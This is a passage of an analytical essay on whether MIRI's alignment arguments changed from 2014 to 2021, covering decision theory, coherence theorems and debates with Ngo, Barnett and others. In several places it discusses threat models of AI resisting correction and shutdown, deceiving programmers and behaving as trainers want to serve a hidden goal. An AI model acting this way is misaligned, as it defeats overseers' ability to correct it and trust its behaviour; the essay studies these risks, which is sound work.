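MIRI's earlier texts already describe its work as an attempt to clear up confusion. This counts against the account critics could still give, that its researchers first tried to write down the mathematics of a safe AI and only after this failed said they had been clearing up confusion. Bensinger wrote that MIRI studied decision theory because a cluster of puzzles in it showed that people did not properly understand what good reasoning is, and not "to make sure that AGI systems are decision-theoretic". Like Soares, he granted that people might make progress without the theory, but he thought they would be "flying blind", unable to tell in advance which designs were promising or to find the root causes of faults.

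One of these puzzles appears in a paper that supported the agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine two identical programs that each have to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, compares actions by what they bring about. Neither program's choice affects the other's, so a program that follows this theory assumes some fixed probability p that the other will cooperate:

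value of cooperating = 2p

value of defecting = 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever p is. But identical programs do the same thing, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have got 2 each by cooperating. The calculation includes a case that cannot occur, in which one program defects while its exact copy cooperates. Many decision theorists still think defecting is rational. Soares and Fallenstein disagreed, and wanted a general account of what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it actually gives. They admitted that nobody had one.

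Soares and Fallenstein described an ideal procedure for finding the best action that, like Shannon's perfect chess player, no one could run. Their aim was "not to identify practical algorithms, directly". In the agenda, too, they expected a theory of decision-making to help even if it was "too idealized to be directly implemented". These passages predate the 2021 conversations by several years and are hard to reconcile with the idea that MIRI once planned to install its decision theory in an AI.

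The same paper supports this defence only in part. In the abstract, Soares and Fallenstein ask for a procedure "suitable for approximation by artificial systems", and in the conclusion they write that designers should understand the solution their shortcuts are meant to approximate. The ideal agent is therefore a target for designers as well as a cure for confusion. Bensinger's comment that implementing an AGI design "won't look like decision theory" suggests a looser connection between the ideal and a real system. MIRI's researchers were less consistent about how closely a real AI would have to resemble the ideal.

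### What the account of changing audiences rules out

Yudkowsky's explanation fits almost any sequence of topics, which makes it suspect. He can say he talked about a topic more because his listeners resisted it, or dropped it because they accepted it or left. Nobody can check what he would have said to a movement led by LeCun, either.

If emphasis follows the audience, people with different doubts should hear about different things in the same period. This happened in autumn 2021, when Yudkowsky spent much of his time with Ngo on consequentialism and much of his time with Christiano on forecasting and the pace of AI progress. His topics clearly depended on whom he was talking to, but that is equally compatible with a view that had stayed constant since 2008 and with one that had changed a good deal.

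To decide between these, readers have to check the claims against the texts from 2014 to 2018. If Yudkowsky's view stayed constant, no early text can deny something he said later, and no early argument can depend on a premise he has since given up. It should also at least count against him if a claim he treated as obvious in 2021 appears nowhere in the older writing, even in passing. The length of a discussion may vary with the audience, but readers can still check whether the claim appears. This test is the best reply to the objection that the account would fit any evidence, and it favours Yudkowsky on the picture of AI as search and on the incentives that goals create by default.

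Self-improvement is harder to fit into this case. In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein thought it likely that people would specify a generally intelligent system, which would then create a superintelligence or become one. If it did so by changing its own design, the outcome would depend "entirely" on how correctly it had reasoned about those changes. They devoted one of their research topics to this kind of reasoning, so they weren't discussing self-improvement only to answer a sceptic like Hanson. By 2021 Yudkowsky granted that AI had gained a great deal of ability without self-improvement, and a change of audience cannot explain a concession about the facts. His defenders can answer that the route to superintelligence is separate from what makes it dangerous, and that Soares and Fallenstein only called the route likely. That seems fair, but the "one view" then covers the danger but not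 the forecast of how it would arise.

Yudkowsky was speaking for himself, whereas Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda. Soares's views are more useful for comparison because he wrote at length in both periods. In 2014 he and Fallenstein described agents with incentives to resist correction. In his September 2021 notes, he attributed the frightening property to the plan itself, whatever produced it, because a plan that works in many different circumstances has to contain ways of getting back on course. He may have found a better way to put the old point, or he may have been making a broader claim that no longer depends on there being an agent.

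## The case that the 2021 statements recast the earlier view

If Yudkowsky had held one view all along, people who studied MIRI's reasoning closely before 2021 should have understood it as roughly the argument he later gave Ngo. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, and Daniel Dewey, who had to advise a large funder on whether to support it, both published accounts of that reasoning in 2017. Neither knew how Yudkowsky would state his argument in 2021, so their accounts are better evidence of the earlier view than anyone's reinterpretation of the old texts today.

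### Taylor on reasoning that nobody designed

Taylor wrote her account after conversations with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) said that it gave "the key motivations" for highly reliable agent design, then MIRI's name for the core of its mathematical research.

She divided an AI's reasoning into a top level, which its designers understand, and subsystems, whose workings they don't understand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has both. Its designers understood how it searches ahead through possible moves and trains by playing itself, but they didn't know what reasoning went on inside its policy network, the trained part that suggests moves.

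Taylor then set out MIRI's main worry. The first AIs able to perform a pivotal act would be good at reasoning about consequences. Ordinary AI development wouldn't put that reasoning at the top level, so it would arise in subsystems, probably "packaged with a random goal", and lead to catastrophe. MIRI hoped to prevent this by discovering a simple core of good reasoning and getting developers to build AI on it.

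Much of this could have come from the 2021 logs. It includes both pivotal acts and dangerous consequentialism more than four years earlier, which makes it harder to argue that Yudkowsky brought them in later to replace an argument that had failed. But Taylor's version depends heavily on where the reasoning happens. She granted that reasoning at the top level would still need the right objective, but this was the hopeful case, and theory was the way to reach it. By September 2021 Soares was attributing the danger to any plan robust enough to work, whatever had produced it. If he was right, moving the reasoning to where designers can see it might help them aim it, but would not make it harmless. The location of the reasoning, which had linked the danger to MIRI's research programme, therefore mattered less to the argument.

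Taylor also took other approaches more seriously than Yudkowsky did in 2021. She thought people might reason about consequences themselves and use limited AIs as tools. Ordinary methods might also stay understandable enough, since the kind of search AlphaGo used already handled some logical uncertainty without a formal theory. Or Christiano might find a way to align an AI whose reasoning was hidden in a subsystem. MIRI had a strong intuition that ordinary methods would not stay understandable, and Taylor admitted to being "somewhat confused" about why. She was writing partly in her own voice, so some of the contrast may reflect differences between her and Yudkowsky rather than a change over time.

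Soares corrected her on one point. He didn't think developers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a powerful AI, and he would have been less worried if they had to. He thought understanding it would help them put the reasoning in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". As in 2014, he thought people could reach dangerous capabilities without understanding them, and this view did not depend on deep learning's later successes.

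### Dewey on mistakes nobody can foresee

Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI despite strong reservations about its research. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he reported that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the research. None of these seemed to capture MIRI's views very well, so he gave a simple one instead. People won't be able to intervene in many plausible kinds of advanced AI once the systems are capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so designers need to understand what they are doing first.

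Dewey gave roughly a 25% chance that such a theory would apply to early advanced AI, partly because he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Few AI researchers championed the theory, which he also counted against it. He estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would help significantly if people did little other alignment research, then halved this to 10% because he thought developers could probably train AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which would leave theory little to add.

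He stressed that the argument he attributed to MIRI "does not revolve around any specific claims about specific potential failure modes". It was about ignorance, and the catastrophe could take any form. In 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that the danger comes from a specific source, a powerful search for plans with high-scoring outcomes. If MIRI's researchers had taken this for granted all along, it is odd that a sympathetic funder who had talked with them for five years left it out of his best summary of their case.

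This is good evidence that MIRI changed how it argued, but the comments under Dewey's post make it weaker evidence that MIRI changed what it believed. Soares called the argument "a decent summary" but said he would put less weight on unforeseen problems, because MIRI often worked from failures that were easy to foresee. A later reply from MIRI's side listed some of these: an AI might seek out extreme solutions, have a goal that matches the intended one only while it is weak, or have reasons to mislead its programmers. The reply called these part of "a background view" that informed all of MIRI's research decisions. This understandably confused Dewey, because Soares had just explained that MIRI did not study logical uncertainty to prevent any particular failure. So in 2017 MIRI presented the research and mentioned the specific dangers when asked, while its 2021 conversations were about those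 dangers.

Soares disagreed more sharply about minor mistakes. He expected that a seriously flawed design would usually not work. He also thought it likely that a safety-conscious team would easily see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. His account is less dramatic than Dewey's summary and fits well with Yudkowsky's later view that people would have little time once AGI became possible.

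### Shimi's complaint that MIRI had not changed enough

Other critics thought MIRI had changed too little. When it published the transcript of Yudkowsky's session with anonymous guests in November 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi posted a long comment that he called a rant. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky dismissed nearly everyone else's work when MIRI's own research was so indirectly related to alignment. He wrote that MIRI had carried on with its research through all the big improvements in deep learning instead of adapting to prosaic alignment, which suggested to him that its researchers were too attached to one framing to drop it. He added that almost nobody outside a core group at MIRI believed prosaic alignment was impossible, and that nobody had given a good argument that it was.

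He later apologised for being "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable", and credited Ngo with persuading him to do so. He still thought the underlying issues mattered, but said others had discussed them better.

Ngo's reply to the original comment is more useful than either the rant or the apology. He thought Shimi had treated two debates as one: how hard alignment is, and how powerful prosaic techniques are. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who studies ageing and meets people who say they agree with him but propose to cure cancer with radiotherapy. The radiotherapy may be excellent and still do nothing about ageing. Shimi answered that he saw more disagreement about the techniques. Ngo suggested checking this by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe would be if nobody did any more research aimed at alignment. He expected their answers to differ widely.

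MIRI's older case for theory needed one claim from each debate: that the problem is hard, and that practical methods are too weak for it without a better understanding of agents. A reader convinced only that the problem is hard would have no particular reason to study decision theory. In the comments under the transcript, Bensinger announced that MIRI would next explain why people who think like Yudkowsky consider alignment hard. The conversations therefore focused on difficulty partly by design, and their limited discussion of what theory would add is only weak evidence that anyone had given up on theory.

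Shimi's complaint is also hard to use as evidence of revision, because he accused MIRI of keeping its framing when it should have changed it. Whether MIRI was wrong to keep it depends on what prosaic work has achieved, and Ngo has since become much more critical of some of that work. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and that the three leading companies pushed towards AGI in the name of safety.

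### Barnett on what language models should have taught MIRI

The most thorough dispute about MIRI's old texts began in October 2023, when Matthew Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The dispute concerns an older claim than the ones Ngo and Yudkowsky debated, but Barnett raises the same question of whether MIRI's researchers changed their argument when the evidence changed and then described the new one as what they had always meant.

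Barnett's argument distinguishes three things. An AI *understands* human values if it can predict people's judgements. People can *specify* those values if they have a function U they can actually consult, which gives each outcome roughly the score that a human would. The AI *cares* if it acts to make U large. People often take Barnett to say that MIRI expected AI to be bad at understanding human values, but he denies this in the opening lines of his post, and he agreed that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligence would understand them. He thought its researchers had expected both specifying the values and making an AI care about them to be hard. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gives sensible answers when people ask it whether an outcome is good or bad. A rough version of U therefore seemed to be nearly available, and Barnett concluded that MIRI should admit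 that this part of the problem had turned out easier than it had claimed.

Several early passages describe how hard it is to capture everything a person values. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish is granted, but the mother is not made safe. Yudkowsky remarked that a description of all the judgements a person would make must be finite, but that this "does not make it small". In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because the goal Mickey gave it "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".

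Another passage by MIRI's researchers helps Barnett. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) named two major technical obstacles to alignment: "specifying the right kind of objective functions" and designing AIs that avoid bad behaviour even when the objective is slightly wrong.

### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said his writing about the complexity of wishes referred to the complexity of what people have to get into an AI's preferences. Getting the same content into its predictions, he said, helps about as much as smooth ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

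Soares pointed to a line in the abstract of the value learning paper that Barnett had quoted: a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also doubted that good answers to moral questions amount to a specification. He wrote that the hard part is singling out something that stays good when a very powerful AI optimises for it, which people can't do directly either.

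Suppose a judge wrongly rates one harmful plan in a thousand as superb and scores everything else correctly. Someone who shows it ten harmful plans will probably not notice the error. An AI that searches a million harmful plans will find about a thousand that the judge rates as superb, and if it looks only for high scores, it may well choose one of them. A judge can therefore match a person's judgement in conversation and still be unsafe for an AI to optimise against. Barnett accepted that optimising a human-level specification to the extreme might go wrong and would need further work.

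Bensinger asked what was new about being able to consult GPT-4, since an AI could always have consulted a person. Barnett thought the function was far more useful in a computer, where developers can use it in training. Bensinger also explained why an AI that learns what people value need not come to value it. Reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but an AI with the wrong preferences may predict the world perfectly well. Another commenter objected that developers decide what training penalises and can penalise bad behaviour too. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal may learn that behaving as its trainers want serves that goal best, which leaves training with nothing to correct.

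He conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about the problem of making an AI care, and that its phrase "value specification" had probably been "needlessly confusing". He also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at general science. Yudkowsky thought it was very bad news that AI had arrived through deep learning, because nobody can see how the networks work. He thought it was slightly good news that language models might be central to AI, because people might find some way to keep readable sentences at the core of an AI's thinking.

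### Which reading the early passages bear

MIRI's researchers are plainly right about understanding. In Yudkowsky's fable about smiles, the AI discusses its plans with the programmers in English and understands them well enough to deceive them. In a passage that Barnett himself quotes, MIRI's revised agenda compares the AI to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but keep using contraception.

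Barnett has the stronger argument about specifying goals. The programmers in the fable fail because each goal they write down leaves something out. Mickey's broom fails for the same reason, and neither story contains an AI that ignores the goal its makers gave it. Taylor and colleagues named two obstacles and did not mention making an AI care about its objective in either. Soares now says that choosing the right target is less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest is pointing an AI at any target at all. A reader of the 2016 paper would hardly have guessed those proportions.

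The division already existed in 2014, though. That year, Soares and Fallenstein ranked finding an architecture that "can at least be aligned with some end goal", whether or not the goal was a good one, as the challenge most ready for research. They were ranking challenges by readiness, not by size. Bensinger recalled in 2023 that MIRI had considered value specification a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the problem since 2014, but neither side quoted an early text that says so.

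It is less clear that GPT-4 supplies the function MIRI had in mind. *Complexity of value*, a page on Arbital, a website that carried many explanations of alignment, defines the idea by what an AI's "preferences or utility function would need to contain" if it could not get more data from humans. A language model has already taken in an enormous amount of such data, so its success doesn't show that values are simple. The standard on another Arbital page, which Barnett cites, is a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A chatbot that judges short descriptions in English falls somewhat short of that standard. But Yudkowsky's 2007 essay was about the judgements an ordinary person would make, and GPT-4 makes those rather well. MIRI's researchers had set more than one standard, and Barnett's case is strong when judged by the lowest.

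Later exchanges have not settled the dispute. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting it, and that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". One reviewer of Barnett's post found this implausible and read the essay as a parable about AI. A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording but had not changed his mind. He restated his point more broadly, saying that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This seems right about how these models handle ordinary requests, but the early texts were mostly about AIs much more capable than GPT-4. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) also explains why some earlier concerns don't apply to language models. Its author has grown more hopeful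 over the past half-decade, mainly because of these models, but still estimates that only 10% to 20% of the work of alignment is done.

### An earlier change of plan

Neither side in the Barnett dispute paid much attention to a change in what MIRI wanted an aligned AI to do. Around 2013 the plan was to build a friendly AI that would reshape the world, ideally by working out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. MIRI or a similar group might have to build this AI itself, without using the usual methods. One participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) expected the fastest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning", very different from what people would build if they started with safety in mind.

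By 2021 Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could carry out one limited pivotal act, which replaced the earlier aim of an AI that would run the future. This change directly affects the Barnett dispute. An AI that does one job and then stops needs much less of what people value in its goals than an AI that runs the future, which needs nearly all of it, so choosing the right values becomes a smaller part of the problem. Soares hinted at this in 2023 when he wrote that, under time pressure, people should aim for a minimal pivotal task instead. The change would explain why specification seems so much more prominent in some early texts than in what MIRI's researchers say now, without anyone having misremembered or covered up a mistake.

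The date of the change is uncertain. Wei Dai, who had argued against MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI since 2004, reopened the subject in 2025. In the discussion that followed, one participant who had worked on alignment for years could not say when Yudkowsky had moved to the limited plan. An AI search tool gave the date as 2014 or 2015, and another commenter thought it was around 2016 but wasn't confident. Taylor's account is stronger evidence, because she discussed both pivotal acts and AIs built for limited tasks in early 2017. The biggest change in MIRI's thinking had therefore happened well before the 2021 conversations, while its researchers were still making the case for theory first.

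## What theory was for: designing agents or explaining them

A mathematical theory of agents can help people design an AI or predict what an AI will be like, whoever designs it. In the agenda papers of 2014 and 2015, MIRI's researchers wanted theory mainly for design. They thought engineers would need a theory that nobody had yet developed. In the 2021 logs, Yudkowsky and Soares relied mostly on existing theory, which they used to explain why capable AIs would be dangerous.

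Both uses involve the formula for expected utility. Economists had used it for decades, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it incomplete because nobody could say what P(o | a), the probability of an outcome given an action, means for a program that reasons about its own code. There was also no good account of how an agent should set probabilities when it has no time to work out what its beliefs imply. Building a reliable agent requires answers to both questions, but predicting that capable agents will pursue outcomes efficiently does not, and Yudkowsky largely left them open in 2021. In his debate with Ngo on September 8, he said that the path to effective agency has only one destination, then added in brackets that this ignores cases where different decision theories each seem consistent on reflection. MIRI had devoted a good deal of its research to such cases.

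### Explaining agents in 2017

In his 2017 Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky had already used theory to describe agents rather than to design them. He begins by asking why an AI would care which formulas are popular with academics. His answer relies on coherence theorems, which show that choices can be described as maximising expected utility if they avoid certain self-defeating patterns.

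In his simplest example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom, and end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have done strictly better. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings avoids the loss, so the argument is no reason to choose one consistent ranking over another.

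Another example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one life, while a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. If he never wastes money like this, an observer can find a price per life, say $500,000, that explains his choices, apart from some options too big for his budget. This price describes his behaviour and need not exist in his head. Robert may be disgusted by the idea of pricing lives and never think of a number.

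Probability enters through a puzzle that bears the name of the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let U₀, U₁ and U₅ be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. The first preference requires

U₁ > 0.9 U₅ + 0.1 U₀

and the second requires

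0.45 U₅ + 0.55 U₀ > 0.5 U₁ + 0.5 U₀

Subtracting 0.5 U₀ from both sides of the second line and doubling the result gives 0.9 U₅ + 0.1 U₀ > U₁, which contradicts the first. So no utilities fit both preferences. Yudkowsky also shows how these preferences could cost people money. The second pair of gambles amounts to a coin toss that leads either to nothing or to the first pair. Before the toss, people with these preferences will pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss leads to the first pair, they will pay another penny to switch back.

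Yudkowsky recommended that people use the formula to check their own decisions and as a default description of any advanced AI that they can't catch going in circles. He admitted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argued that an AI will still look coherent to people if its remaining mistakes are too subtle for them to notice.

Yudkowsky was therefore already using theory to explain agents in 2017, while MIRI was still making the case for theory first. His essay, though, leaves the argument that a coherent AI would be dangerous to other pages he recommends. One of them covers "the controversial counterfactual" in the formula, the same gap that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to fill for designers.

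### From plans that work to plans that are dangerous

In 2021 Yudkowsky's argument started from success at difficult tasks. He told Ngo that if an AI is trained to do hard enough things, the parts of its thinking have to stop interfering with each other and work well together. He said the AI might think explicitly about utility functions only later, or never.

Soares gave an example of a plan that trips over its own feet: trade five oranges for two apples, then trade two apples for four oranges. Each round costs one orange. Someone who starts with 20 oranges can go round 16 times, after which they have four left and can't afford the first trade. If the trader cares only about fruit, no values can justify both trades. Let x be the value of an apple, measured in oranges. The first trade makes sense only if

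2x ≥ 5, so x ≥ 2.5

and the second only if

2x ≤ 4, so x ≤ 2

Yudkowsky argued that training which rewards results will tend to remove losses like this one piece by piece, without anything in the system needing to check that the whole is consistent. He compared this to proving a general statement about numbers. Nobody can test the statement against every number, but if each step in the proof is valid, the statement is true of all of them. Similarly, he argued, an AI whose individual choices don't undo each other will behave, at least roughly, as if it gave outcomes consistent values and steered towards the ones it valued most.

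The theorems don't determine which outcomes those are. A trader who values an apple at three oranges makes the first trade and refuses the second. One who values it at 1.5 oranges does the opposite, and one who values it at 2.2 refuses both. None of them can lose fruit through a cycle of trades, so the theorems allow all three valuations. Soares therefore thought he could be fairly confident that a plan capable of changing history was consistently aimed at something, but "not at all confident" what it was aimed at.

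He compared such a plan to a laser, expanding on a remark of Yudkowsky's. A laser's photons travel in step in one direction, while the actions in a clumsy plan partly cancel out. To hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors, a laser has to be refocused and redirected on the way. A plan that works in many circumstances also needs ways to correct its course. People's attempts to stop or redirect the plan are like more fog and mirrors, which is why Yudkowsky thought the analogy showed that corrigibility is unnatural for a powerful planner.

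Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a plan's danger comes from the work it has to do, whatever produced it, and that even a time machine with no thoughts could produce a dangerous plan. In his notes, Soares illustrated this with an imagined plan for a Silicon Valley start-up that would bring wealth and acclaim to almost anyone who followed it. The plan would have to include superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' weak points and putting pressure on them. Those methods would work just as well if no scheming mind had produced the plan.

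Ngo tried to separate planning from wanting by describing an AI that works out which plan would reach a goal in a hypothetical situation but does not try to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a little safer if anyone could build it. But he objected that someone could give it a description of the real world as its hypothetical situation, and the same program would then produce plans that work in the real world. Soares expected some readers to object that writing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that a single command would remove the difference.

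This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a planner would be harmless, but it is less convincing as an argument that only the plan matters. Whether a plan contains steps meant to manipulate the people who carry it out depends on how the AI selected it, and people who receive a written plan have some chance to read it and refuse. Yudkowsky replied to a similar suggestion by asking why people had not already come up with the plan if they could follow it. But many things, such as crossword answers, are easier to check than to find. The theorems don't establish how far this is true of plans that could save the world.

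The theorems support only the middle step of the argument, from consistent choices to steering toward a target. To conclude that capable AIs are dangerous, Yudkowsky and Soares also needed the premises that training won't reliably set the target and that most targets give an AI reasons to resist people. They believed both, and the agenda contained versions of both, but neither is a result about coherence.

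### How much coherence rules out

Coherence alone rules out very little. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a problem that Shah had raised. For any history of behaviour h, however foolish it looks, we can define a utility function that gives h a value of 1 and every other history a value of 0. Whoever produced h then counts as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Even the fruit trader is coherent if he wants to make exactly those trades, so the example works only because everyone assumes that he wants fruit.

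Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed, in the sense of consistently making certain outcomes more likely. The word "force" in her title is apt, because the arguments describe a pressure toward goal-directedness that doesn't guarantee agents will become goal-directed. AI Impacts points out that an entity without the relevant kind of preferences would not be subject to this pressure.

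Another reply is to limit what the agent may care about. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2024), considered an agent that moves through a series of states and values only the state at some final time. Suppose the agent can end up with either a house or a boat, and it chooses the house from one starting state but the boat from another. If it cares only about which it ends up with and isn't indifferent between them, no values explain both choices. Coherence therefore rules out some behaviour, but only after someone has decided what the agent's values can be about. For an AI whose values come out of training, people don't know that in advance.

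Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes two kinds of result. Some are supposed to show that an agent without consistent preferences must be following a dominated strategy. Others show only that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, a particular mathematical structure describes them. In a 2023 post, *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the famous theorems about expected utility establishes the first, stronger kind of claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, for example, starts from four axioms about preferences and doesn't involve dominated strategies.

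Thornley focused on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. If the agent is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo, and still can't when the Lisbon job comes with a small bonus. She prefers Lisbon with the bonus to Lisbon without it, but has no preference between Oslo and either version of Lisbon. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to give Oslo the same value as both versions of Lisbon, which differ in value.

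Someone could exploit her by getting her to trade Lisbon with the bonus for Oslo, then Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus. Thornley pointed out that she can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After turning down the bonus, she would refuse the plain Lisbon job. She doesn't prefer that job to Oslo, so refusing it leaves her no worse off by her own standards.

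Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether expected utility theory can be defended by showing how people who violate it lose money. He objected in the comments that once the woman has accepted Oslo, the bonus is gone, and he saw no reason why an unavailable option should affect her choice between two available ones. Thornley answered that Gustafsson was writing about what rationality requires, whereas he was asking what advanced AIs will do. An AI could remember what it had turned down and follow the rule whether or not philosophers considered it rational. Gustafsson did not see why artificial agents should be different.

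Other readers thought Thornley's title was wrong, since the theorems exist and are relevant to coherence. One compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions can fail. Another reader defended Thornley, arguing that no real agent has complete preferences, because working them out takes time and computation. Another reply, closer to Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, was that someone who picks Oslo and sticks to it looks, from outside, like someone who slightly preferred Oslo all along.

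Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, and Yudkowsky's remark to Ngo that a dozen mathematical spotlights all point at utility was too strong. Thornley's argument weakens Yudkowsky's prediction less, because an AI that follows Thornley's rule wastes nothing and may be very effective at pursuing the outcomes it does rank. But the argument does leave room for capable AIs that have no preference between certain outcomes, which matters for the problem of shutting an AI down.

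Researchers have begun to test whether language models satisfy the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites one such test by Tak and colleagues, and discusses recent research suggesting that models differ substantially in how rational their answers are, partly because of their designers' choices. This is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's argument, because a model can answer questions about gambles inconsistently and still carry out a long task competently. But it does suggest that designers have some influence over how coherent a model is.

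The paper also uses the theorems for design, turning several of them into penalties that developers can add during training. Each penalty is zero only if some consistent beliefs or preferences could explain the model's behaviour. The paper describes these penalties as a complement to other training signals, because coherence doesn't determine the objective. Soares had said much the same about lasers. Developers who used the penalties would be deliberately strengthening a property that he and Yudkowsky expected training to produce anyway.

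### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

If the theorems can't show by themselves that trained AIs will behave like expected utility maximisers, someone has to establish it from evidence. On September 14, 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what evidence there was. Ngo asked how much weight Yudkowsky put on successful predictions in economics. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped people to survive on the savannah, yet they had gone to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions that someone had made with the theory.

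Yudkowsky replied that expected utility hadn't produced many new predictions, because people had already made the same ones from common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities connected with reproduction. A sceptic might object that everybody already knew people enjoy orgasms. But Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, and that organisms could just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills. Ngo accepted that most of a theory's predictions won't be new. He pointed out, however, that biologists have also derived surprising predictions from evolution, and he expected the same of expected utility if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed.

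Yudkowsky then predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to give weights to outcomes and to the possible ways of reaching them. It will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Ngo pointed out that this had not been tested yet. Yudkowsky turned to the example of people, who want some things more than others and look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. He said his fears about alignment came from nothing more exotic than this.

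Ngo found it strange that a theory with such strong implications about things nobody could check offered so little that people could check. He argued that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know, and that testing it on new predictions is the best protection. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said people could either reason carefully about those or profess humility while relying on another, unstated theory. Ngo thought the theory's lack of successful new predictions about either example was a more serious omission because there were only two.

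Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to the source of their disagreement when Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability are deep theories too. Ngo said they are, and that they have led to successful new predictions. His example for probability was most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility, including methods for deciding when to stop searching, but he thought that would be too easy. He was right that mathematics doesn't need experimental support, but the claim that it describes a particular thing does. Addition, for example, gives the wrong count when two raindrops merge into one. The coherence theorems may all be correct, but Ngo doubted that trained networks fit them.

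Yudkowsky's essay contains a sharp prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. If people maximise expected utility, they will not make the choices that most people make in Allais's puzzle. That prediction fails, as Yudkowsky knew, so in the debate he defended a looser claim, that effective agents "by default, usually, roughly" weigh outcomes by how likely they are. This is true of people, but it is so loose that confirming it is little evidence of how closely an AI will fit the theory. Yudkowsky also conceded that he would not have hedged if the subject were thermodynamics, but said that even without a map he would still try to work out which way was north.

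Ngo already had these doubts in 2018, when he coined the term "realism about rationality" for a mindset he thought common among people who favour MIRI's research. He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. All three concepts help people make predictions, but physicists can define momentum exactly in a short formula, while an organism's fitness depends on countless details of its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, and he said his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to this view.

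In 2018 this was mainly a reason to doubt that theory would help designers, and in 2021 Ngo had much the same reason to doubt that it could predict what AIs would be like. Changing the use of the theory did not remove the objection and, if anything, made it more serious, because someone predicting what training will produce can't make the AI fit the theory, as a designer can. Ngo later changed his mind about the general question, writing that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised. This didn't supply the missing predictions, but it gave MIRI his support on the point he had long found least convincing.

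### What a proof could be about

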